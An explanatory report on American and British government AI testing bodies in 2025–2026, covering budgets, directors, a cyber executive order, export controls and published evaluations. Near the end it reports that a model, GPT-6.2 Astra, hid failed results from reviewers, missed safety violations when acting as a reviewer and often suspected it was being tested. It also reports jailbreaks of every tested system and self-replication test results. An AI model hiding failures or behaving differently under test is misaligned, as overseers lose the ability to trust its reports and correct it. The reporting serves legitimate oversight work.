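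CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, dated 8 July 2026, gives a later example of such access. It compares the Chinese model with versions of Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that ran without the external safety filters used in the public versions. These versions still had the refusals that their developers had trained into them.

CAISI's ties with other agencies also grew. The institute had founded the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce in November 2024 to share expertise and run joint tests. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories took part. By May 2026, participants came from more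 than ten agencies, whose evaluators could join CAISI's tests and comment on them.

Later in May, the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about the three new agreements, according to *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* in Transformer, a publication about AI policy. Transformer found that testing continued but that the results had little influence on the administration's decisions about particular models. Neither federal officials nor developers had a legal duty to act on what CAISI told them.

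### Money and staff in 2026

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer. Congress provided $10 million. The other $5 million is half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances federal technology projects.

Both parts of the funding are less secure than the total suggests. The explanatory statement for the 2026 spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, allows "up to" $10 million for CAISI out of at least $55 million for NIST's AI work. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which members of Congress asked for NIST's full funding to continue, describes the $10 million as allocated, but the statement sets it only as a maximum. The loan covers only two years.

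Some of the loan may date from the Biden years. In July 2024 the fund awarded $13.8 million to the Energy and Commerce departments, partly to establish AI safety standards, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). Potomac Officers Club's *TMF Invests in Nuclear Upgrades, AI Safety Standards Development* puts Energy's share at $3.8 million, which leaves $10 million for Commerce. The amounts match, but neither source establishes that this is the loan in CAISI's 2026 budget.

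Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for 2026, $492 million more than the president had requested. CAISI's $10 million is about half of one percent of that. Its total budget is about a sixth of the UK institute's, and CAISI has to use it to test models from five American developers, follow Chinese models and carry out the rest of its seventeen tasks.

CAISI has a small staff, but Transformer credits it with some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Chris Fall became director in spring 2026 after the White House removed his predecessor, who had been in the job only days.

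In December 2025, CAISI was inviting software engineers, AI researchers, and cyber and biosecurity specialists to register their interest. By 30 September 2026, NIST's *Careers at CAISI* described six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment and partnerships, and none was hiring. The teams may have filled their posts or run short of money, but either way CAISI was not preparing to expand, even though the number of developers with testing agreements had grown.

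### Why companies kept supplying models

Companies could legally have stopped cooperating in January 2025, but none is known to have withdrawn. They have said little about why they stayed. Four explanations are plausible, and each fits different evidence.

One possible explanation for the companies' cooperation is that CAISI offers useful expertise, some of it classified. A company can test whether its model explains a published attack, but it may not know which details would help a hostile state. People from the National Security Agency or a nuclear laboratory may know. Companies have given CAISI models without safeguards, which supports this explanation, because a company that wanted only to look cooperative could hand over the public version. AI companies also signed a letter asking Congress for more money for NIST, according to ARI, which organised it.

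However, Transformer observes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have made classified findings, which would not appear in a public document, but without public ones the case for its usefulness rests largely on the government's own description.

Fear of regulation explains less of the companies' cooperation than the timing in May 2026 suggests. The three new agreements came one day after reports that the White House was considering "pre-clearance" of new models, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* pointed out. Companies may well have preferred voluntary tests to compulsory ones. But lawyers are unlikely to have negotiated three agreements in a day, although the companies may have known of the plans earlier. Fear of regulation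 is also a poor explanation for why the companies kept cooperating in early 2025, when the administration was dismantling AI rules.

A weaker but more persuasive version of the argument is that companies may support voluntary testing because it makes compulsory testing seem unnecessary. When Lutnick renamed the institute, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, welcomed the continued emphasis on voluntary testing and asked that CAISI receive the resources it needed (CIO Dive). The industry would have had little reason to ask for this if it wanted no testing at all.

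Officials kept the institute mainly because the government itself wanted national security information. The institute's work on cyber and biological threats appealed to Republicans who disliked the language of AI safety, and competition with China gave it another purpose. But the government's interest gives a company reason to cooperate only if officials can reward or punish the company. By mid-2026 the Commerce Department had shown that they could, by using export controls against Anthropic's models. The five agreements came before that, so the export controls can't explain them.

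The remaining explanation is that developers wanted the government's goodwill. Giving officials early access is a small burden for a large developer, while being the first to withdraw would attract attention. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted new terms that matched the Trump administration's priorities, as companies seeking good relations would. Anthropic kept cooperating even though the administration was hostile to it, which especially suggests this motive, but its behaviour would also make sense if it valued the tests. xAI fits the explanation less well. Its first agreement was secret and so brought it no public credit, and in early 2025 Musk hardly needed a testing agreement to gain influence in Washington.

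The little effort that cooperation took, along with some mixture of goodwill and useful expertise, explains why companies cooperated in 2025 better than fear does. Pressure from the government probably mattered more in 2026. The public evidence doesn't show more precisely how much each motive contributed, but the balance affects how long access will last. Companies that come for expertise will stay as long as CAISI keeps its specialists and its links to the security agencies. If they come mainly to please the administration, access could end when the president's priorities change, even if CAISI keeps all its staff.

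## US model testing moves toward security agencies in 2026

CAISI staff kept testing models in 2026, and no developer is known to have stopped supplying them, but other officials increasingly decided who saw the results. Between April and August, the White House reportedly forced out one CAISI director and told the center to stop publishing its assessments. It also gave the central decision about which models count as dangerous to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks.

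### Three directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but he lasted only four days. Transformer reports that the White House removed him, partly because of the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic.

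The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), published by the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, reported that Burns was still going through onboarding when the department chose Chris Fall instead. The Daily Signal also withdrew an earlier statement that Burns would leave CAISI. The two accounts are compatible because a new official can begin work before the formalities end. The department gave no reason for its change of mind, but the reported reason fits the circumstances, since Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply-chain risk.

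If the Post is right, the White House objected to Burns' former employer rather than to any plan Burns had for CAISI. Few organisations outside the leading AI companies give people experience testing frontier models, so a rule against former employees of one of those companies would exclude many of the best candidates for the job.

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed that he was resigning after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An official told Axios that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. But in April a department spokesman had called Fall "the next Director" and praised his scientific leadership, without any hint that he would soon leave. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting director while still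 running NIST. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks.

Technical staff can run a benchmark without a permanent director, but they are less able to insist on publishing the result or to defend CAISI's role when larger agencies divide up the work. The White House settled both publication and the division of work while CAISI's director was new to the post and, according to the department, temporary.

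The web section on testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI was deleted in May, between Burns' removal and Fall's resignation. This is the least serious of these events. The agreements are not known to have ended, and the unexplained deletion could have resulted from a dispute over wording or from housekeeping. But it made the agreements harder for outsiders to follow, shortly before the White House restricted CAISI's reports.

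### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns defending computer systems. For example, it gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which AI companies and infrastructure operators would cooperate to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches. Section 3 deals with the AI models themselves. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the US law firm Ropes & Gray, calls it the most consequential provision for AI developers.

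The process begins with a classified test of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities. Section 3 gave the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to develop this "classified benchmarking process". It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking. The three agencies had to consult several officials, including the Secretary of Commerce through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI, which had been testing frontier models' hacking ability since 2024 with help from NSA specialists.

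Next, officials set the threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". According to the order, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", who must first consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and, as appropriate, others from the Department of War. The Commerce Department is not on this second list.

The order does not make clear enough what the NSA director determines. The preceding sentence in the order is about the threshold, so read literally, the director sets the threshold. No other sentence assigns the decision about an individual model, and a developer can only "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether its model qualifies. Presumably the agency that sets the threshold also decides which models exceed it. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, instead read the passage as a power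 to decide when the government should share assessments with developers and researchers. IAPS listed how the government would identify covered models among the important questions the order left open.

A developer with a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". This period ends before any public release, though press reports often shorten it to 30 days before release, which suggests release to the public. If the framework had existed when Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to about 50 companies on 7 April, and those companies had counted as trusted partners, the government's access could have begun on 8 March, long before any public version. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered its model for three days would also be within the terms.

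Under the order, the developer and the government together choose trusted partners to get the model early, in order to promote "secure innovation" and strengthen critical infrastructure. The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as examples of operators that might need such tools. An electricity company could use a covered model to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before attackers had anything as good. This is a sensible use of a delay, but it also gives officials a say in which businesses get a valuable product first, and the order neither defines a trusted partner nor sets criteria for choosing one.

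The order does not specify what happens if the tests go badly. The government can tell the developer what it found and help select the first users, but section 3 gives it no power to postpone a release or demand a safeguard. The section states that it does not authorise any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

That disclaimer covers only what officials may do under section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export controls. A developer could therefore decline the voluntary test without breaking any rule and still need the same government's permission to sell its model abroad. Ropes & Gray, in the subtitle of its analysis, calls this a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications".

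### The instruction to stop publishing

On 9 June, a week after the president signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies implemented the order (relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). The officials included National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whose office coordinates the government's cyber policy. The directive came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyber attacks or develop biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep evaluating models internally and working with other agencies.

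The Journal also reported disagreement inside the administration, where some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did. The newspaper described the order as a victory for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. OpenAI, one of the companies whose models were being tested, had called for a stronger CAISI the week before.

The report relies on unnamed sources, and the White House neither confirmed nor denied it. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, told the Journal that numerous agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda. Transformer later treated the halt as established. CAISI's publication record is inconclusive. CAISI published nothing on a named model between its DeepSeek V4 Pro report of 1 May and mid-July, but it had left longer gaps before, when no one had reported an instruction to halt.

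The public lost less in June than news coverage suggested, because the US institute had published no stand-alone assessment of an American model since its test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. Even before June, readers could not look up what CAISI had found in a new model from Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

The change was more serious for CAISI. Before June, as far as is known, it had been free to decide when a result was ready to publish. In May it used that freedom to report DeepSeek V4 Pro's cost advantage, which can't have pleased the administration. If officials can block reports, readers of the next one will have to wonder whether it was allowed out because officials liked its conclusion.

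### The framework nobody outside can read

The agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, and the White House finalised it that month but kept it from the public. The administration has since withheld records in a lawsuit involving the nonprofit Protect Democracy. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

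Outsiders therefore don't know which developers have joined, how many models have crossed the threshold or what role, if any, CAISI has in the tests. They also don't know whether a developer may publish the government's findings about its own model. The order provides for "nondisclosure requirements" where appropriate, which could restrict officials, developers or both.

The government has an obvious reason to classify the test questions and probably the threshold. Keeping the terms of participation secret is harder to justify. Developers must see those terms to decide whether to take part, and disclosing how long testers keep a model or which agency runs the test would do little to help an attacker.

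The thresholds and proposed questions in the revoked Biden rule appeared in the Federal Register, where trade associations and think tanks could criticize them. The 2026 cyber threshold may be much better designed, but because it isn't public, critics cannot check whether it is too high or whether agencies apply it unevenly.

### Export controls on two Anthropic models

The Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming any licensing requirement. The department used export controls, which limit what a company may supply to foreign countries or foreign nationals. The government limited access to citizens and Anthropic then suspended access to Fable 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power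 center* (2026) reports that both models came down after a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Online services don't usually check customers' citizenship, which may explain why a restriction on foreigners led to a withdrawal for everyone.

The controls began on 12 June and the models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, of what it called a de facto licensing system. For those 19 days, a company's ability to sell its best models depended on Lutnick, a cabinet member who was also responsible for CAISI. Within a week of the controls, Axios wrote that he was "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could spread to other developers. By then Lutnick was discussing wider access to advanced models with other governments at the G7 summit.

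OpenAI's case is weaker evidence of government pressure. According to Lawfare, the company initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but developers also limit releases for their own reasons. Anthropic, for example, confined Mythos Preview to selected companies in April, before the order existed. OpenAI may have agreed with officials about the risk. Even so, a request carries more weight when it comes from a government that can restrict exports.

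It is much less clear that CAISI's tests influenced either decision. The process in the June order did not produce the export controls, because on 12 June its agencies still had seven weeks to develop the test and set the threshold. CAISI did have relevant data at some point that summer. Its July report on a Chinese model includes ExploitBench results for Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. ExploitBench is a public test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript software into working attacks. CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57%, GPT-5.5 at 41% and Claude Opus 4.8 at 38%.

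An official with those figures could reasonably have worried more about Anthropic's next model than about its competitors'. But in the same report, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on difficult hacking challenges, 71% to 66%. CAISI finished the report almost four weeks after the controls began, and may not have had all these results when they began. Neither the Commerce Department nor Anthropic is known to have cited a CAISI finding as the reason for imposing or lifting the controls.

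Axios mentions CAISI's director, Fall, in its account of Lutnick's part in AI policy, which suggests that Fall was at least close to the discussions. Still, the evidence supports Transformer's judgement that the tests had little influence on such decisions. The department that housed CAISI made a drastic decision about two models, and there is no public sign that it needed CAISI's testers to do so. CAISI may have advised officials privately, but if nobody can tell whether a test mattered, developers have little reason to take the next one seriously.

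### The case for secrecy and its critics

The concern that models might help attackers, which was behind the reported halt, is a reason for some secrecy. A report that describes exactly which stages of an attack a model completes, and how testers prompted it, would help a criminal choose a model and use it well. Test questions also lose their value when they become public, because developers may train on them deliberately or by accident. And the NSA may be unable to explain why a model's answer is dangerous without revealing one of its own techniques.

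These are strong reasons to protect questions and methods, but weaker ones to withhold results. In April the UK institute published Mythos Preview's success rates. Readers could not repeat the attacks from those figures, but a company's security team could see that weakly defended networks had become easier to attack. If a score is too sensitive to publish immediately, an agency can wait until the developer has added safeguards.

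Senator Budd's office (2026) argued for publication in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Budd did not object to the NSA's new role, called the agency's expertise critical, and agreed with the effort to secure critical infrastructure. Budd argued that open findings help outside researchers and build up the American testing industry, and that CAISI had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese products through its studies of DeepSeek. The senator asked the administration to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

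The argument suited its audience because it presented publication as a way of competing with China. But evidence that DeepSeek's models are easy to hijack only supports publishing assessments of Chinese models, and readers who want to know whether an American product is safe need results on American models too. Budd's broader point about helping researchers would cover both, but an administration could satisfy most of the letter by publishing only the assessments of Chinese models.

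The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation, raised a different concern, that one agency both sets and applies the standard. Under the June order, the NSA helps to build the test, its director sets the threshold, and the agency probably also judges individual models against it. If the test misses an important kind of attack, the people who designed it would have to notice the gap themselves. In most fields of safety testing, one body can write a standard and others can check products against it, so differences in their results reveal errors. A classified benchmark makes such outside checks very difficult.

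A model with exceptional hacking ability would also be useful to the NSA itself, because part of its job is to break into foreign systems. Mitchell cites an Axios report that the agency was already using Mythos Preview in April. The NSA might still assess such a model honestly, but it has a reason to prefer early access for itself and few other users. CAISI, as part of a standards agency, has less reason to want access restricted.

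Giving a second agency equal access would be difficult in practice. Few people understand both advanced cyber attacks and frontier models, many of the relevant facts are classified, and the order does not supply the time or money a second agency would need. The NSA director must already consult CISA and the White House offices, which provides some check, but the director does not need their consent, and most of these officials have security responsibilities too. Having CAISI repeat some of the NSA's tests would be cheaper than creating another body, since CAISI has the agreements with developers and has worked with the NSA before.

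### Which assessments came back

CAISI resumed publishing reports on named models on 17 July, 38 days after The Wall Street Journal's story. The first covered GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes it as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June. Its overall capability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model from December 2025. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released only four months before it.

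The full report also covers how easily people could misuse the model. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it refused none of the ten tasks in which testers had it build an attack as an agent. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. None of 31 publicly available hijacking attacks succeeded against it, an improvement over earlier Chinese models. CAISI warned that refusals offer limited protection because a person who downloads the model's weights can remove its refusals.

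Six days later, CAISI and the UK institute published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's new model, shortly before the company planned to release the weights. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cyber tests, and only a few of those, because of how the model was hosted. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench. It did not gain the ability to run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome, on any of the 41 tasks, whereas the best models did on an average of 20.

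The testers also ran Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", the UK institute's simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, three months earlier. By July, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, the best in seven of ten attempts.

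This result is useful to network defenders and relevant to the June controls. Keeping a dangerous American model from foreign users gains time, but a Chinese developer was about to give away Kimi K3, which had a little of the same ability. Kimi K3 was far less reliable, so the delay probably had some value. People outside government could begin to estimate that value only because the comparison was published.

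NIST lists one more assessment by the centre of a named model, GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released on 14 August. All three known reports after the June halt therefore concern Chinese models. They appeared before or soon after the framework was complete, so either the pause never applied to foreign models or officials ended it early for them. Budd had praised reports of this kind, but nothing shows that the letter caused them.

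CAISI still publishes scores for American models because it needs them for comparison with Chinese models. Its GLM-5.2 report contains dozens of scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On PortBench, the unpublished software test, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. The report also compares the safeguards of public versions of Opus and GPT-5.5 with those of the Chinese models.

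A researcher can learn quite a lot about American models from CAISI's reports comparing them with Chinese ones, but the comparisons have serious limits. CAISI chooses them to measure a Chinese model's progress, so it does not examine the American models' weaknesses in the same detail or recommend changes to those models. The reports also appear when a Chinese developer releases an important model, which may be months after the American model's release. No assessment devoted to an American model is known to have appeared since the halt.

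### The name CAISSI and the autumn publications

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that federal agencies had to adopt the new term and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition, so agencies were to start using the term before it was defined in law.

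CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, dropping "AI" from its full name. NIST gives no date or reason for the change on the centre's page, but the order is the likely cause. NIST's careers page still used the old name on 30 September, and official pages used the new one in October.

The duties listed on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page closely follow those that Lutnick announced in June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is still assigned to lead "unclassified evaluations", which in 2025 made up most of the government's testing of frontier models. After the June 2026 order, that role leaves the centre outside the classified process that identifies covered frontier models, although the May agreements allow its testers to work in classified environments.

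Most of the centre's known work that autumn was on methods. In October it produced a chemistry benchmark with the AI company Scale. It also issued practices for preparing for and responding to incidents that occur while models are being trained or evaluated. Such incidents had become a pressing concern in August, when agents in a British cyber test acted against real people.

On 24 November the centre released a draft of NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) for public comment. It covers how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI model. An ordinary benchmark measures what a model does by itself. A typical uplift study gives one group the model and another group only the tools they would otherwise have, such as a search engine, then sets both the same task. If 35% of the first group succeeded and 20% of the second, the uplift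 would be 15 percentage points.

For biological and chemical risks, this can be more informative than a benchmark score. A model might answer difficult exam questions perfectly but be little help to a novice in a laboratory, perhaps because the novice doesn't know what to ask or can't carry out the instructions. A model with mediocre scores might still help a beginner past the one step that would otherwise have stopped them. The studies are slow and expensive because they need enough participants to separate a real effect from chance, and a newer model may appear before they finish. Shared practices would at least make it easier to compare different developers' studies.

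Such guidance lets other testers do better work, and publishing it requires no developer's permission. It doesn't measure how much uplift a particular model provides; the centre or a developer would have to run that study and release the result. Comments on the draft close on 22 February 2027.

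## The UK institute, which has no regulatory powers

While American officials moved model testing towards the NSA in 2026, the British government gave its own testers more money and a larger diplomatic role. The UK institute is a useful comparison because it has grown under three prime ministers from two parties, although companies have never had a legal duty to cooperate with it. Its weakness is that its access to models depends on companies based mostly in the United States.

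### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set aside an initial £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". In November he announced at the Bletchley Park summit that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute.

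The companies had therefore helped persuade the prime minister that the government needed to understand their models. This partly explains why they later cooperated without a law requiring it. It also gave critics reason to question the institute's independence.

Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. A minister could have closed it about as easily as President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, so its survival depended on cross-party support. That support was still evident in November 2026, when Andy Burnham, the Labour prime minister since July, credited Sunak in front of MPs with founding "a global asset".

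### The renaming of February 2025

The government changed the institute's name to the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained the change ten days later in a ministerial statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). He wrote that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on".

| Change | Subjects in the statement |
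|---|---|
| Set aside | Freedom of speech; deciding what counts as bias or discrimination |
| Kept | Chemical and biological weapons; cyber attacks; harm that comes from the models themselves, without a malicious user |
| Added or given more weight | Fraud, child sexual abuse and other crime, with a new criminal misuse team working alongside the Home Office; closer work with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory and the national security community |

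Kyle also promised that the institute would test models wherever they came from, whether open or closed.

Kyle's claim that little had changed has some support. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, describes its first published tests, which covered cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, but not bias. However, the statement made this omission a rule, and the institute would now need a minister's approval to work on bias.

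The British list was also broader than the one Howard Lutnick gave CAISI four months later, because it included the possibility of people losing control of AI systems. By mid-2026 the institute was also researching how AI systems influence people and how society could become more resilient to them, neither of which is a security subject in the narrow sense. Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing, that the government has interpreted AI safety as preventing harms "whether accidental or deliberate", a definition the institute's work still fits fairly well.

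### Money and staff

The public figures are patchy, but they show steady growth.

| Date | Money | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million initially, for the taskforce | – |
| May 2024 | – | More than 30 |
| Mid-2026 | £66 million per financial year | More than 100 |
| October 2026 | An additional £120 million, period not stated | – |

The government announced the £120 million on 23 October 2026, five days before its Budget. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the sum but not the number of years it covers. Added to the institute's existing £66 million a year, it would bring annual funding to £186 million if spent in a single year, or £106 million if spread over three. The same package included £100 million for a separate laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats.

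Transformer's July 2026 comparison put the UK institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The official British figure of £66 million supports this. At the exchange rate in the Hürriyet report, it is about $89 million, or 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million. Excluding the American loan, the ratio is nearly nine. The October increase will widen the gap unless Congress acts.

Transformer also reported that the UK institute had more than three times CAISI's staff, which is harder to confirm. The institute publishes a minimum number of technical staff but no total, and CAISI is not known to have published a head count. If Transformer was comparing CAISI's whole staff with about 100 British technical staff, CAISI would have fewer than about 33 people. That is plausible for an office with six teams, but it is only an inference.

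Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with attracting top technical people even though it pays less than private companies. Keeping its leaders has been harder. Jade Leung, who had helped to build the institute, stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). PoliticsHome reports that Geoffrey Irving had also recently left his role as chief scientist. Neither departure is known to have been political, but both removed experience that extra funding cannot quickly replace.

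### How the institute gets models

At Bletchley in 2023, leading companies agreed in principle that governments should test new models before release. They did not agree on when a tester would get a model, for how long, or with how much access. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the big developers had not let the institute test a model before release. The institute's first results, published the same month, came from models that were already public.

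Access improved later that year, when the institute and its American counterpart tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before their release. The government then put more of its relationship with developers in writing. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025), by the institute's director at the time, describes memoranda between the government and Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, a Canadian developer, each with a commitment to work with the institute. A separate research agreement with Google DeepMind provides for shared data and joint publications. One of its subjects is whether people can monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

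These documents make cooperation more routine, because a company's staff know whom to call and the two sides don't have to restart negotiations for each model. But they did not prevent the White House from asking companies in September 2026 to withhold new models from the institute. The administration wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) gives a shorter explanation: "Because they're American companies".

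The security argument has some merit, because a model that can find unknown flaws in American networks is sensitive and each additional tester increases the risk of a leak. But Britain is a close intelligence ally of the United States, its testers had handled such models for almost two years, and the two institutes had published a joint assessment two months earlier.

The administration had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The request was not a legal order, and the companies had signed nothing that obliged them to follow it. They were evidently more willing to disappoint the British government than their own. A British law might not have changed that, because the companies would then have faced conflicting demands from two governments.

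Even without early access, the institute could test closed models once they went on sale, and open-weight models at any time. Research by the AI Security Institute suggests how far behind it would be if it tested only open-weight models. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute would still learn what released models could do, but too late for the developer to fix anything before release.

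### What the tests have found

By the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. On 18 December it published two years of results in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The main findings were:

- Models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024.
- The length of the cyber tasks that models could complete alone, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling about every eight months.
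- In simplified tests of the steps a model would need to copy itself, success rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.
- Testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. However, the time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, a change that CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ as systems advance* also reported.

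The cyber figures were out of date within four months, by which time Mythos Preview was solving most of the institute's expert-level challenges. A model that can complete the separate steps of self-replication in a test might still fail to combine them against real defences, or might never try. The House of Lords Library points out that nobody knows whether AI systems would use such capabilities.

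The improvement in safeguards matters for policy because developers can influence it. Several hours of expert work will deter a casual user but is a small obstacle for a determined group, which needs to find a universal jailbreak only once.

In *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, Faisal (2026) reports on the institute's more recent evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which found that the model hid failed results from reviewers. When the model acted as a reviewer itself, a role developers increasingly give to AI models, it missed known safety violations in 19% of transcripts, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought. A developer that added the chain of thought to make its checks stricter could therefore have weakened them.

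In 85% of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use, so good results are less reliable evidence than bad ones. Every evaluator faces this problem, and legal powers would not solve it.

The institute also looks for flaws that developers can fix. Beaumont reports that tests with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities in their protections against biological misuse, including new universal jailbreaks. Beaumont also reports in the same review that an exercise with the security company Grey Swan found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents. These are almost certainly different kinds of vulnerability, so the counts are hard to compare.

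Transformer reported that later system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic credit the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with finding none. Beaumont's account of the UK institute's work with both companies makes the first claim easy to believe, but the second rests on Transformer alone. Developers decide what goes into a system card, so the cards are better evidence that the UK institute finds useful things than that CAISI does not.

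### Influence and the letter of 29 November 2026

The institute's influence is clearest inside the British government. Until September 2026, Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, so worrying test results could reach Downing Street quickly. Beaumont had previously been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Transformer judged that the institute had more influence across government than CAISI, partly through its work with the National Cyber Security Centre.

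On 29 November the institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. Their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) argued that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that this was speeding up development. As AI systems did more of the work, people would be less able to monitor it. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the directors wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems. They concluded that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but stressed that they were "highly uncertain".

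Faisal cites two figures, both supplied by the companies themselves, for the trend behind the letter. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. The institute can test finished models itself, but it depends largely on what companies choose to tell it about how they use AI internally.

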